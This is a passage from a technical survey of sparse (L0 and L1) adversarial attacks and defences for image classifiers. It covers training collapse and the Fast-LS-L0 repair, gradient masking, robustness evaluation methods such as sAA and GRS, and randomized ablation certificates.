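For ImageNet-100, Zhong and Liu trained with a budget of 1,200 pixels and tested on 500 images with k = 200 perturbed pixels, about 0.4% of each image. Under sAA, accuracy was 0% for the undefended network, 1.8% for a PGD0-trained network and 61.2% for the sAT network. The sAT network was also more accurate on clean images than the undefended one (86.2% against 83.0%). Zhong and colleagues later trained a network with 20-step sTRADES, which reached 75.8% under sAA and 84.8% on clean images. Training took about 359 hours (15 days) on one GPU.

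Zhong and Liu also used GTSRB, a benchmark for recognising traffic signs in photographs, with k = 600. All the networks classified at least 99.8% of clean images correctly. Under sAA, accuracy was 0.3% for the undefended network, 0.0% with PGD0 training and 85.4% with sAT.

The traffic-sign budget is less informative than it seems because Zhong and Liu resized all the original photographs, which measure between 15 × 15 and 250 × 250 pixels, to 224 × 224. In the smallest photographs, each original pixel becomes a block of more than 200 pixels, so 600 changed pixels cover the area of fewer than three original ones. The attack also changes the image after resizing, so it can add finer dots than the original photograph could contain.

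### Patches, and what they imply for the L0 results

Sparse-PGD can also attack with solid shapes. The mask then marks the positions of whole rows, squares or other patterns, and the attack spreads each mark over the pixels of the shape. Zhong and Liu tested the L0-trained networks against such attacks, along with networks trained on the shapes themselves. These are some of the results under a version of sAA adapted to patches:

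| Attack | Undefended | L0-trained | Trained on the same patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, two 3 × 3 squares | 1.7% | 46.7% | 72.3% |
| CIFAR-10, one 5 × 5 square | 1.7% | 26.7% | 55.9% |
| ImageNet-100, two 10 × 10 squares | 4.0% | 10.0% | 35.8% |
| ImageNet-100, one 14 × 14 square | 1.7% | 14.6% | 39.6% |

The L0-trained networks use sTRADES on CIFAR-10 and sAT on ImageNet-100. Zhong and Liu attribute these networks' lower scores to the usual weakness of adversarial training against types of perturbation not used in training.

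But most of these patch attacks are also L0 attacks within the budgets of the earlier tests. Two 3 × 3 squares contain 18 pixels, fewer than the 20 that the CIFAR-10 test allowed, and both kinds of attack can set pixels to any valid value. The L0-trained networks have the same clean accuracy in both sets of tests, 89.8% on CIFAR-10 and 86.2% on ImageNet-100, so they are almost certainly the same networks. If so, the robust accuracy of sTRADES on CIFAR-10 at k = 20 is at most 46.7%, not 61.7%. The same reasoning lowers the figure for sAT on ImageNet-100 at k = 200 from 61.2% to at most 10.0%, because two 10 × 10 squares contain exactly 200 pixels.

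The ordinary version of sAA missed these attacks even though they were within its budget. Restricting the search to squares makes it far easier, because there are about 400,000 ways to place two different 3 × 3 squares in a CIFAR-10 image, compared with roughly 5 × 10⁴¹ sets of 20 pixels. Training also misses these attacks, since a 20-step attack with a free choice of pixels will rarely produce a solid block.

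## Why single-step L0 training collapses and what repairs it

Training with Sparse-PGD spends most of its time on the attack. A 20-step attack runs up to 20 forward and backward passes before each network update, and the update needs about one more. On ImageNet-100, 20-step sTRADES took 15 days. A one-step attack would avoid most of this work, as Fast-EG-L1 does for L1.

Under L0, simply cutting the number of attack steps in training fails. When Zhong and colleagues went from 20 steps to one, robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 under sAA at k = 20 fell from 36.2% to 0% for sAT and from 61.7% to 31.0% for sTRADES.

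Accuracy on clean images gives little warning of catastrophic overfitting under L∞ or L1, but under L0 it swings up and down throughout training, which suggests a problem beyond overfitting to a weak attack.

### Wrong pixels, not wrong sizes

An L∞ attack changes every coordinate, so it doesn't have to choose pixels, and the main error in a one-step attack is how far it moves. A collapsed L∞ network often classifies the image correctly after the full step but wrongly partway through it, so shrinking the attack's changes towards zero exposes the weakness.

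Zhong and colleagues ran this interpolation test on networks trained with one-step sAT. They scaled the changes δ from a one-step attack with k = 20 by a factor α between 0 and 1, and had the network classify x + αδ. Hardly any of these images fooled the network at any α, yet sAA fooled it on nearly every image. The two attacks also picked almost entirely different pixels. Zhong and colleagues conclude that the one-step attack fails because it changes the wrong pixels, not because it changes them by the wrong amount.

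Neither result is conclusive alone. The interpolation test only scales one set of colours up and down, so other colours at the same pixels might still work. Low overlap is weak evidence because an image may have many damaging sets of pixels, so two runs of a strong attack could also have little overlap.

However, outside evidence supports the diagnosis. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* tests GreedyPixel, an attack that ranks pixels by their gradients at the clean image, then changes them one at a time in that fixed order. With k = 10, an undefended CIFAR-10 network kept 36.8% accuracy against GreedyPixel and 0.1% against Sparse-RS. GreedyPixel takes many steps to set the colours, but it ranks the pixels using a single gradient, as a one-step attack must.

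A one-step attack also never checks whether its chosen pixels raise the loss. The same paper introduces Gradient-guided Random Search (GRS), which uses the gradient to propose pixel swaps and keeps a swap only if the loss improves for the attacker. The 20-step sTRADES network correctly classified 58.0% of images under GRS, compared with 87.2% when GRS accepted every proposed swap. However, checking alone does not make a short attack strong. Sparse-RS also checks every swap, and Zhong and Liu got almost no robustness from training on it for 20 steps.

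Training can make this problem worse through gradient masking, since one bad gradient per image is enough to mislead a one-step attack. Even 20-step training seems to cause some gradient masking. On the nine publicly available robust models in the GRS experiments, adding a random pixel in the colour indicated by the gradient's sign helped the attack 1.3 to 3.0 times as often as adding it in a random extreme colour. On the sAT and sTRADES networks, it helped 0.84 to 0.90 times as often, so using the gradient's sign was worse than picking an extreme colour at random.

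### Why the usual remedies fail

Many remedies for L∞ collapse assume that the attack's direction is roughly right and try to make one long step more accurate. For example, gradient alignment penalises the network if its gradients at the clean image and at a random nearby point differ in direction. This makes a linear prediction of the loss more reliable over the small distances that L∞ allows. But an L0 attack can turn a pixel from black to white, and a prediction that is accurate for small changes may rank the pixels incorrectly for changes that large.

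In *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training against l0 Bounded Perturbations*, the peer-reviewed version of the study, Zhong, Huang and Liu (2025) conclude that existing fast training methods for other norms do not properly deal with the L0 collapse. Jiang and colleagues stabilised L1 training by spreading the same budget over more coordinates, but this remedy does not carry over easily to L0, because an L0 attack can only change more pixels if its budget rises.

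Zhong and colleagues also find that raising the training budget, as 20-step training does, only partly makes up for badly chosen pixels and makes training less stable.

### How the training gradient can jump

Zhong and colleagues explain the instability by the shape of the loss that adversarial training minimises. For one image, write this worst-case loss as

L\*(θ) = the maximum over allowed changes δ of L(θ, x + δ)

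To update the parameters θ, training finds the worst change δ to the input and computes the gradient of the loss with δ held fixed. If a small update to θ changes which δ is worst, the next gradient may point in a very different direction.

This can happen in a model with one parameter, θ, and two pixels, A and B. Suppose the attacker can change only one pixel (k = 1), and the loss is 1 + θ if it attacks A and 1 − θ if it attacks B. The worst-case loss is then 1 + |θ|, which is smallest at θ = 0. At θ = 0.05 the attacker picks A, the slope is +1, and an update of size 0.1 moves θ to −0.05. The attacker now picks B, the slope is −1, and the next update moves θ back to 0.05. Training alternates between these two values unless the updates become smaller.

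An L2 attacker can divide its budget between the pixels. With a budget of 1 and the same effects per unit of change, its worst-case loss is √(2 + 2θ²). The slope is about 0.07 at θ = 0.05 and −0.07 at θ = −0.05, and it passes smoothly through zero. An L1 attacker with a budget of 1 would put its whole budget on one pixel and produce the same jump as the L0 attacker, which is consistent with the instability of L1 training.

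For real networks, Zhong and colleagues prove two bounds. They assume that the network's outputs, and the gradients of those outputs with respect to θ, change at a limited rate as the parameters and the image change. The first bound limits how fast the worst-case loss can change as the parameters move, so the loss itself never jumps. The second concerns its gradient. If δ₁ and δ₂ are the worst changes for parameters θ₁ and θ₂, then

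‖∇L\*(θ₁) − ∇L\*(θ₂)‖ ≤ A‖θ₁ − θ₂‖ + B

where A is a constant and B grows with the distance ‖δ₁ − δ₂‖. As the two networks become more alike, the first term shrinks to zero, but B need not. The further apart the worst changes for neighbouring networks can be, the larger the jump that the bound allows.

The budget limits this distance. Two L0 attacks can change entirely different pixels, each by the full range. The table gives the greatest possible Euclidean distance between two attacks on a CIFAR-10 image at common budgets, including the doubled L1 budget that Fast-EG-L1 uses in training:

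| Budget | Greatest distance between two attacks |
|---|---|
| L2, 0.5 | 1.0 |
| L0, 1 pixel | 2.4 |
| L∞, 8/255 | 3.5 |
| L1, 24 | 6.9 |
| L0, 20 pixels | 11.0 |
| L0, 120 pixels | 26.8 |

L0 has by far the greatest distance between attacks at the budgets people use for training. The table also suggests why a larger training budget both helps and hurts. Going from 20 to 120 pixels makes the attack more likely to include damaging pixels, but it more than doubles the greatest distance between attacks, and with it the possible size of the jumps.

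### Measured roughness, and what it supports

To check the theory, Zhong and colleagues measured the curvature of the worst-case loss for networks trained against attacks in each norm. They computed the largest eigenvalues of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the parameters. These eigenvalues give the loss's curvature in its most sharply curved directions. They were larger for L0 than for L1, L2 or L∞, even when the L0 attacker could change only one pixel.

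The distance argument does not explain the one-pixel result. Two one-pixel attacks are at most 2.4 apart, which is less than the maximum for two L∞ or two L1 attacks, so distance alone would make L0 smoother than either. One possible reason is that real attacks differ in how close they come to these limits. A one-pixel attack can cover the full 2.4 by switching to another pixel, whereas an L∞ attack covers 3.5 only if every coordinate reverses direction. A network's gradient may also be more sensitive to one large local change than to small changes everywhere.

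The Hessian does not measure the jumps directly either. An L0 attack tends to set the pixels it changes to 0 or 1, so the worst perturbation usually stays the same when the parameters move slightly. The Hessian then describes the curvature for that fixed perturbation, while the jumps happen at parameter values where the worst perturbation switches to a different one.

The proofs therefore show only that large jumps are possible under L0, because an upper bound doesn't tell us how large the jumps usually are. Measurements show that the L0 loss is rougher in practice, but they compare networks with different training histories. The evidence linking roughness to collapse is mostly correlational. Some more direct evidence comes from 20-step training, which chooses pixels much better than one-step training but still collapsed or diverged when Zhong and colleagues removed early stopping. Bad pixel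 choices are therefore probably not the only cause.

### Fast-LS-L0

Zhong and colleagues' repair, Fast-LS-L0, keeps the one-step attack and smooths the loss. It combines soft labels, a loss that uses both clean and attacked images, and random noise.

An ordinary training label gives the correct class a probability of 1, while a soft label spreads some of that probability over other classes. Fast-LS-L0 gets its soft labels from self-adaptive training (unrelated to sAT), which gradually replaces each image's label with a running average of the network's predictions. If each update keeps nine-tenths of the old label and the network gives the correct class a probability of 0.7, the label for that class falls from 1 to 0.97 after one update.

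Soft labels make the loss less sensitive because the class probabilities add up to 1, so they cannot all fall together. Suppose a small change in the parameters lowers the correct class's probability from 0.6 to 0.5 and raises that of the only other class from 0.4 to 0.5. With an ordinary label, the cross-entropy loss rises by 0.18. With a soft label of 0.8 and 0.2, it rises by 0.10, because the second class's higher probability offsets part of the increase. Zhong and colleagues prove that soft labels never raise their bound on how fast the worst-case loss can change, and can lower it.

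Mixing in clean images acts on the jumps in the gradient. Consider a weighted average of the two losses:

(1 − α) L(θ, x) + α L\*(θ)

Here α is between 0 and 1. The loss on the clean image involves no attack, so it adds no jumps, and α shrinks the jumps from the worst-case loss. In the two-pixel example, α = 0.5 reduces the size of the jump in the slope from 2 to 1. Fast-LS-L0 uses the sTRADES loss, in which the KL term replaces the worst-case loss, so this formula describes it only approximately.

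The random noise is added to the training image before the attack, an idea from single-step L∞ training. The noise varies the images on which the attack computes its one gradient, but it is less directly connected to the smoothness bounds.

The table shows robust accuracy under sAA on CIFAR-10 at k = 20:

| Training method | Attack steps | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| sAT | 1 | 0.0% |
| sAT with soft labels | 1 | 29.3% |
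| sTRADES | 1 | 31.0% |
| Fast-LS-L0 | 1 | 63.0% |
| sAT | 20 | 36.2% |
| sTRADES | 20 | 61.7% |

Soft labels alone bring sAT most of the way back to its 20-step result, although they do not change how the attack works. Soft labels and the sTRADES loss each recover about 30 points, and the full method recovers about twice that, so the two seem to address partly different problems. We cannot tell from these figures whether smoothing helps the attack find better pixels or helps the network tolerate badly chosen ones.

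Fast-LS-L0 takes about 50 minutes to train on CIFAR-10, compared with about five and a half hours for 20-step sTRADES. This speedup is smaller than the roughly tenfold one expected from counting passes through the network, because the 20-step attack stops early on images that already fool the network.

### Larger images, and the gap that remains

On CIFAR-10, Fast-LS-L0 slightly outperforms ordinary 20-step training, but the comparison is uneven, because soft labels and noise can also improve 20-step training. The results on ImageNet-100, again under sAA but with k = 200, allow a fairer comparison:

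| Training method | Attack steps | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| sTRADES | 20 | 75.8% |
| sTRADES with soft labels and noise | 20 | 77.8% |
| Fast-LS-L0, two versions | 1 | 72.4% and 72.8% |

The attack maximises a different loss in each of the two versions of Fast-LS-L0, but their results here are almost the same. The better one is 3.0 points behind ordinary 20-step training and 5.0 points behind 20-step training with the same smoothing. Extra attack steps therefore still help, but much less than they did before smoothing. If the test used 500 images, as Zhong and Liu's ImageNet-100 test did, the standard error is about two points, so small differences in this table mean little. Losing a few points of robustness may be reasonable for anyone who cannot spend 15 days on a training run.

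Independent tests have so far covered the 20-step baselines but not the repair. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* tested the CIFAR-10 networks trained with 20-step sAT and sTRADES on 2,000 images and measured robust accuracies of 35.2% and 61.3% under sAA, close to the original figures. Under GRS, sAT was almost unchanged at 34.8%, but sTRADES fell to 58.0%. Counting an image as broken if either attack succeeded lowered the figures to 31.9% and 56.3%.

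The paper did not test Fast-LS-L0, so the method's 63.0% score comes from sAA alone. Fast-LS-L0 uses the same training loss and type of attack as 20-step sTRADES, so a stronger attack could well lower its score by a similar amount. Solid blocks of pixels would be a harder test, since they lowered the accuracy of an L0-trained sTRADES network much further than GRS did.

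## Testing a claim of robustness to L0 or L1 attacks

Most of the L0 accuracies in the last two sections come from Sparse-AutoAttack, and many L1 results come from L1 AutoAttack, so these results are only as reliable as those tests. Both tests combine several attacks because a single attack can overstate a network's robustness by tens of percentage points.

### The two standard tests

sAA runs its three attacks one after another, for 10,000 iterations each, and every attack gets only the images that the earlier ones failed to break. Zhong and Liu start with the version of Sparse-PGD that updates proposed colours everywhere, continue with the version that updates only the selected pixels, and finish with Sparse-RS. The order affects only the running time. Each iteration of Sparse-PGD takes a forward and a backward pass through the network, and a backward pass costs about as much as two forward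 ones. An image that survives the whole test therefore costs about 70,000 forward passes. On the sTRADES network, 1,000 images took about two and a half hours on one GPU.

The usual budgets are k = 20 on CIFAR-10, with 10 and 15 as easier options, and k = 200 on ImageNet-100. Zhong and Liu made Sparse-RS a stronger attack by tuning its settings, so a paper that uses the defaults may report a higher accuracy for the same network.

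The L1 test adapts AutoAttack, the standard ensemble for L∞ and L2. Its four attacks, as Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) list them in *Adversarial Frontiers*, are two versions of the gradient attack APGD with different loss functions; Fast Adaptive Boundary, which searches for the nearest point at which the predicted class changes; and Square Attack, a random search without gradients. For L1, Croce and Hein supplied L1-APGD as the gradient attack. The usual L1 budget on CIFAR-10 is 12. ImageNet has no settled budget, and Scionis and colleagues use 40 while Croce and Hein used 60.

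Running the full L1 ensemble matters even for an undefended network. In *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026) attacked 1,000 correctly classified CIFAR-10 images with an L1 budget of 4. The network still classified 3.8% of them correctly under L1-APGD alone, and 1.5% under L1 AutoAttack.

### When one attack gives the wrong answer

Under L0 the disagreements are much larger. The table shows some of Zhong and Liu's results, at k = 20 for CIFAR-10 and k = 600 for the enlarged traffic signs:

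| Network | Sparse-PGD, better version | Sparse-RS | sAA |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, trained with L1-APGD | 17.9% | 25.0% | 16.9% |
| CIFAR-10, trained on PGD0 with TRADES | 27.3% | 4.9% | 4.5% |
| CIFAR-10, sAT | 75.3% | 36.2% | 36.2% |
| Traffic signs, trained on PGD0 | 0.0% | 37.6% | 0.0% |

Testing the traffic-sign network only with Sparse-RS would give an accuracy of 37.6%, when its true accuracy under attack is 0%. The attacker may change 600 of the 50,176 pixels in each image, so a search without gradients needs far more than 10,000 queries. For the sAT network, testing only with Sparse-PGD would overstate robustness, because accuracy is about 75% under Sparse-PGD but 36.2% under Sparse-RS. The full sAA ensemble also gives 36.2%, so its result for this network comes from Sparse-RS, although the two Sparse-PGD runs use most of the computing time.

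Varying the budget shows how badly Sparse-PGD does on this network. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* tested the sAT network at several values of k, using 2,000 images at k = 20 and 1,000 at the others:

| Pixel budget k | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 | 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse-PGD, better version | 80.1% | 78.1% | 77.2% | 75.0% | 72.0% |
| Sparse-RS | 73.0% | 59.2% | 47.2% | 35.2% | 19.5% |

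When the attacker can change six times as many pixels, the network's accuracy falls by only 8 points under Sparse-PGD, but by more than 50 under Sparse-RS. Accuracy that hardly falls as the budget grows is a sign that the attack is failing, since extra pixels lower accuracy only if the attack uses them effectively.

This is gradient masking, and the most likely cause is that sAT trains on Sparse-PGD itself. Training can lower the loss on attacked images by making the network harder to fool, but it can also do so by making the gradients point at harmless pixels, so that the attack produces weaker examples, and nothing in the procedure favours the harder-to-fool network.

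Zhong and Liu instead attribute the masking to the L0 set not being convex, which means that projecting onto it often pushes an attack's steps away from the gradient direction. That is true for every network, but Sparse-RS beats the better version of Sparse-PGD by only 0.6 to 3.2 points on their four L∞-trained networks, compared with 39 points on sAT. Non-convexity may explain the small gaps, but the large one appears only after training on the attack.

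The damage also affects gradient attacks that sAT never trained on. The sAT network still classifies 78.0% of images correctly under PGD0 and 76.6% under SAIF, another gradient attack. CornerSearch, which uses no gradients, lowers the network's accuracy to 52.1% on 1,000 images. Several gradient attacks can therefore give similar accuracies that are all about twice as high as they should be.

### Letting the gradient propose and the loss decide

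*Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* treats every attack with a pixel budget as a search that repeatedly proposes new pixels and colours, then decides whether to accept them. Sparse-PGD proposes changes using the gradient and accepts all of them, so it can keep moving to worse positions when the gradient is misleading. Sparse-RS accepts only improvements, but it chooses pixels without using the gradient, which wastes queries wherever the gradient is informative. On an L∞-trained transformer for ImageNet, with a budget of k = 50 pixels, Sparse-RS leaves 40.3% of images correctly classified, compared with 30.5% for Sparse-PGD.

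GRS combines gradient-based proposals with a check on the loss. It starts from k random pixels and repeats these steps:

1. Use the gradient to predict how much each unchanged pixel would help the attack at its best colour, and how much each changed pixel is helping now.
2. Draw some unchanged pixels to add, favouring those with high predictions, and the same number of changed pixels to drop, favouring those that seem to help least.
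3. Give each new pixel the extreme colour that the signs of the gradient indicate.
4. Run the network on the result, and keep the swap only if it lowers the margin, which is the score of the correct class minus the highest other score.
5. Until the attack accepts a swap, avoid proposing the same pixels again.

A temperature T controls how closely the draws in step 2 follow the gradient. GRS standardises the predictions, so a pixel's score z is its distance from the average in standard deviations. It then draws each pixel with probability proportional to exp(z/T). At T = 4, which GRS uses for adding pixels, a pixel two standard deviations above average is 1.6 times as likely to be drawn as an average one. At T = 1, which it uses for dropping pixels, the ratio is 7.4. An infinite temperature makes every pixel equally likely, as in Sparse-RS, and a temperature near zero almost always picks the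 pixel with the highest score.

The two temperatures differ because of measurements the paper made during trial searches, which compared the gradient's predictions with the true effect of adding or dropping single pixels on 12 CIFAR-10 and five ImageNet networks. On the four robust ImageNet networks, the rank correlation between the predicted and true effects was 0.63 to 0.65 for dropping pixels but only 0.06 to 0.12 for adding them. The highest-ranked additions could be the worst. On two of these networks, the gradient predicted that adding the top 0.1% of pixels would lower the margin by 0.07 to 0.08 each, but adding them raised it by 0.02 to 0.05 on average.

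These measurements also help predict which attack in sAA will work better on a given network. The correlation for dropping pixels was at least 0.36 on the CIFAR-10 networks where Sparse-PGD beat Sparse-RS, and at most 0.25 on those where Sparse-RS did better. On sAT and sTRADES it was negative. An evaluator could therefore measure a few hundred single-pixel changes before deciding how much to trust a gradient attack.

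The main comparison covers 18 settings, 13 on CIFAR-10 and five on ImageNet. GRS beat sAA or came within one percentage point of it on 17 of them, and its lead was statistically significant on eight. The exception was an L2-trained CIFAR-10 network, where 6.4% of images withstood GRS and 4.7% withstood sAA. For each image that survives, GRS uses 30,000 forward passes and sAA uses up to 70,000. On a GPU, GRS ran 3.7 to 5.0 times faster than the three sAA attacks run in full.

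sAA is still useful alongside GRS. Across the CIFAR-10 settings, GRS broke 455 images that sAA missed, but sAA broke 263 that GRS missed. GRS also needs gradients, so it can't test a model that only returns scores. So far the evidence for GRS comes from the preprint that introduced it.

For the L0-trained networks, the most useful results come from giving the search more time. These longer runs use a slightly different variant of GRS, which performs about equally well on CIFAR-10:

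| Attack | Cost in units | sAT | sTRADES |
|---|---|---|---|
| sAA | up to 7 | 35.2% | 61.3% |
| GRS, 10,000 steps | 3 | 34.8% | 58.0% |
| Variant, 10,000 steps | 3 | 34.2% | 58.0% |
| Variant, two runs of 10,000 steps | 6 | 32.4% | 55.8% |
| Variant, one run of 23,000 steps | 6.9 | 32.1% | 55.3% |

The longest run uses roughly as much computation as sAA and lowers the accuracy of sTRADES by six points, and neither network's accuracy clearly levels off. More steps alone may not find the minimum accuracy, because solid blocks of pixels lowered the accuracy of an L0-trained sTRADES network further in Zhong and Liu's tests.

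The paper leaves open why GRS beats Sparse-RS on sTRADES. Removing all use of the gradient from the variant raised the network's accuracy under attack from 58.0% to 61.8%, about the same as under Sparse-RS. Yet every measurement of single-pixel changes on that network suggests that the gradient should be useless or harmful to the attack. The gradient evidently carries some information about combinations of pixels that these measurements miss.

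### Searching for the smallest change

With sAA or GRS, the evaluator fixes a budget and the attack may use all of it. A minimum-size attack instead looks for the smallest change that fools the network on each image. Cinà, Villani and colleagues (2024), in *σ-zero*, do this for L0 by replacing the count of changed coordinates with a smooth sum:

Σ δᵢ² / (δᵢ² + σ), with σ = 0.001

A coordinate that changes by 0.5 adds 0.996 to this sum, one that changes by 0.01 adds 0.09, and an unchanged one adds nothing. The sum is therefore close to the number of changed coordinates when the changes are large, and unlike that number it has a useful gradient. The attack minimises this sum, divided by the total number of coordinates, plus a loss that is at least 1 while the network classifies the input correctly and zero once it misclassifies it. This mainly pushes the input towards misclassification at first,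 and then reduces the number of changed coordinates.

Gradient steps tend to leave many tiny changes, so σ-zero sets every change below a threshold to zero after each step. If the image currently fools the network, σ-zero raises the threshold to make the next perturbation sparser. Otherwise, it lowers the threshold. Fast Minimum-Norm (FMN), which works for L0, L1, L2 and L∞, instead adjusts a radius, shrinking it after a success and expanding it after a failure.

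One run of σ-zero gives the measured accuracy at every budget. Suppose that a network classifies five images correctly, and the smallest changes that the attack finds for four of them have sizes 4, 9, 15 and 31, while it finds nothing for the fifth. The measured accuracy is 60% at a budget of 10, 40% at 20 and 20% at 40. A curve of these results can show that a defence holds at the usual budget but fails just above it. The curve also tests the attack. σ-zero should be able to fool any ordinary network if it may change the whole image, so an image that survives at that budget points to a problem with the search.

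Minimum-size attacks can be weaker at a particular budget. In the GRS experiments at k = 20, nine robust CIFAR-10 networks still classified 19 to 37% of images correctly under σ-zero, compared with 5 to 14% under sAA. Part of the gap arises because Cinà and colleagues count coordinates, so σ-zero gains nothing from putting its changes in the same pixel. An attacker with a pixel budget can change all three channels of a pixel and use only one unit of the budget. On ImageNet at k = 50, σ-zero matched GRS on two of the five networks.

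Scionis and colleagues build ensembles from minimum-size attacks. They start with a pool of attacks and their variants, which use different random starts and target classes. They then repeatedly give more queries to whichever attack most improves the combined accuracy curve per query. They choose the allocation on 17 defended networks and check it on 13 others. They grade an ensemble by comparing its accuracy curve with the best curve the whole pool can produce.

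Their L1 results are reassuring. At the standard budgets, their largest ensemble matched or beat L1 AutoAttack on 10 of the 13 new networks, but its average advantage over all 13 was only 0.6 points. On the L1-trained network from Jiang and colleagues, the two tests gave 51.7% and 52.0%. The ensembles share some methods, but only L1 AutoAttack includes a gradient-free attack, so their agreement suggests that this network does not rely on masked gradients.

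The L0 grades are harder to trust because every attack in the pool uses gradients. The ensemble scored 98.2% of the best possible on sAT and 98.1% on sTRADES, but a grade near 100% means that the ensemble does nearly as well as the pool, whose estimate may be far from the network's true robustness. In the GRS experiments, σ-zero, the main member of this ensemble, left 78.4% of the sAT network's images correctly classified at k = 20, while Sparse-RS left 35.2%. Scionis and colleagues acknowledge that their pool does not faithfully test defences that obscure their gradients.

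The same problem affects a shortcut they propose for comparing defences. They reject a new defence if its curve after 4,000 queries is already below an established defence's curve after 12,000, since further queries could only lower the new defence's curve. But the established defence's curve is also just an upper bound, so if that defence's gradients mislead the attacks, the shortcut can reject the better network.

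### An L1 result is not a test of sparsity

L1 attacks are reputed to concentrate their changes on a few coordinates. Shirian and colleagues asked how much the attacks depend on this concentration. They kept the total L1 budget but capped the change to any one coordinate, and projected onto the combined limits after every step. Tightening the cap only removes allowed changes, so a perfect attack could never do better under a tighter cap.

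They ran L1-APGD, SLIDE and FMN on six pairings of dataset and undefended network, with a budget of 4 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and 20 on ImageNet. For each of the 18 combinations of attack and pairing, they found the tightest cap at which the attack kept at least 95% of its original success rate. This cap was at most 32/255, about an eighth of the pixel range, and sometimes as low as 2/255. At these caps, the attacks kept a median of 97% of their original success rate.

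Capping the change to each coordinate forces an attack to spread its changes over more coordinates. To use an L1 budget of 4, an attack must change at least 32 coordinates with a cap of 32/255, and at least 510 with a cap of 2/255. For L1-APGD on an ImageNet ResNet-50, a cap of 4/255 lowered the success rate only from 89.0% to 85.0%. Another comparison gave capped and uncapped attacks the same L1 total, to check that the capped attacks weren't simply making smaller changes overall. The cap reduced the typical largest change from 0.46 to 0.016.

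Defended networks varied more. On Croce and Hein's L1-trained network, L1-APGD kept most of its small success rate when the change to each coordinate was capped at 32/255. On two L∞-trained transformers, it kept 95% of its success rate only when changes could span the full pixel range. This makes sense because L∞ training protects against small changes at every coordinate, which leaves large changes as the attacker's best option.

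An undefended network can therefore fail an L1 test without facing a sparse attack. The L0-trained networks sAT and sTRADES are an extreme case. Scionis and colleagues measured their accuracies under L1 AutoAttack with a budget of 12 at 0.0% and 0.2%, although under sAA both networks withstand 20 fully changed pixels on a substantial share of images. Resistance to L1 attacks doesn't carry over to large pixel budgets either, as the L1-trained networks' low accuracy at k = 20 showed, so testing robustness to sparse attacks requires an L0 test.

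Shirian and colleagues also found a case where adding a cap made an attack more successful. On an ImageNet vision transformer, L1-APGD fooled 63.5% of images without a cap and 78.8% with a cap of 32/255. Any perturbation allowed under the cap is also allowed without it, so the uncapped search missed successful attacks on at least 15% of the images. Either its 100 steps were too few or it handled the larger search space badly. On a ResNet-50, repeating the search five times narrowed a similar gap from 4.0 to 2.0 percentage points.

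### Checking a published claim

A reader can catch many inflated claims from a paper's description of its experiments:

- Find out whether the budget counts pixels or coordinates, since withstanding changes to 20 coordinates is much easier than withstanding changes to 20 colour pixels. The same budget also means less on a larger image, and k = 20 on CIFAR-10 is about 2% of the pixels, compared with 0.04% on a standard ImageNet picture.
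- Look for a gradient-free attack, and for separate results from each attack. If the gradient attacks leave far more images standing than the gradient-free one, the gradients are probably misleading and the reported accuracy depends on a single random search. A paper that gives only the ensemble's figure hides this.
- See what happens with more iterations or restarts. Zhong and Liu say that Sparse-RS is still improving at 10,000 queries, so a result at that setting is a stopping point chosen for reasons of cost. A convincing paper shows the accuracy levelling off, and also shows it falling towards zero as the budget grows.
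- Check that the attack ran through any preprocessing. Median filters and colour rounding looked effective until He and colleagues put them inside the attack loop. Shirian and colleagues give a measure of how much this can matter. When they ran FMN without a cap and clipped the finished changes to 16/255, it fooled 3.8% of images. When they enforced the same cap during the search, it fooled 91.9%.
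- Check the number of test images. For an accuracy near 50%, the 95% margin of error is about 4.4 points with 500 images, 3.1 with 1,000 and 1.0 with the full 10,000 of CIFAR-10. Comparing two attacks on the same images is more precise, because only the images that exactly one of them breaks matter. On sTRADES, GRS alone broke 100 of the 2,000 images and sAA alone broke 33. That imbalance is nearly six standard errors, whereas the same difference in accuracy between two separate samples of 2,000 would be only about two.

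## Randomized ablation and its L0 guarantee

A certificate does not depend on how good the known attacks are, unlike the accuracies under attack reported in the last few sections. For L0 attacks on large networks, most certificates come from randomized smoothing, which replaces a single prediction with a vote among predictions on randomly altered copies of the image.

### The principle of randomized smoothing

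If the random alterations are much larger than any change the attacker can make, a given altered copy is nearly as likely to have come from the attacked image as from the clean one. The vote shares for the two images then cannot differ by much, so the attack cannot overturn a large enough majority. The guarantee depends only on the votes, so the base classifier can be any network, however fragile.

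The best-known version adds Gaussian noise to every coordinate. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) proved the first tight guarantee for it, meaning that nobody can derive a larger radius from the vote shares alone. If the noise has standard deviation σ, the winning class has a vote share of p₁ and the runner-up has p₂, no change with an L2 length below

r = (σ/2) · ( Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂) )

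can alter the answer. Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability p. With σ = 0.5 and vote shares of 90% and 10%, the radius is 0.64. Turning one colour pixel from black to white has an L2 length of 1.73, so even this large majority does not certify a single full pixel change. Sparse attacks call for a different kind of randomness.

### Hiding all but a few pixels

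Levine and Feizi (2019), in *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation*, hide pixels instead of adding noise. Let d be the number of pixels in the image and e the number that each copy keeps. The procedure is as follows:

1. Pick e of the d pixels at random, with every set of e equally likely, and hide all the others.
2. Classify this copy with a base classifier that learned from images with equally many hidden pixels.
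3. Do this for 1,000 copies and take the class with the most votes as the candidate.
4. Classify 10,000 fresh copies and count the votes for the candidate.
5. Compute from this count a lower bound on the candidate's true vote share, which is its share over all possible sets of e pixels. The bound holds with a probability of at least 95%.

An MNIST image has about 4 × 10⁷³ possible sets of 45 pixels, so the defender has to sample them. Step 4 uses fresh copies because reusing those from the first round would inflate the estimate for a class that won that round by luck.

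The network must distinguish hidden pixels from black ones. Levine and Feizi therefore give each greyscale value s two channels, s and 1 − s. Black becomes (0, 1), white becomes (1, 0), and a hidden pixel is (0, 0), which no real shade can produce. Colour images use six channels, two for each colour. Filling hidden pixels with the average pixel value of the training set works almost as well, probably because few real pixels have exactly that value.

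### Why k changed pixels can move only so many votes

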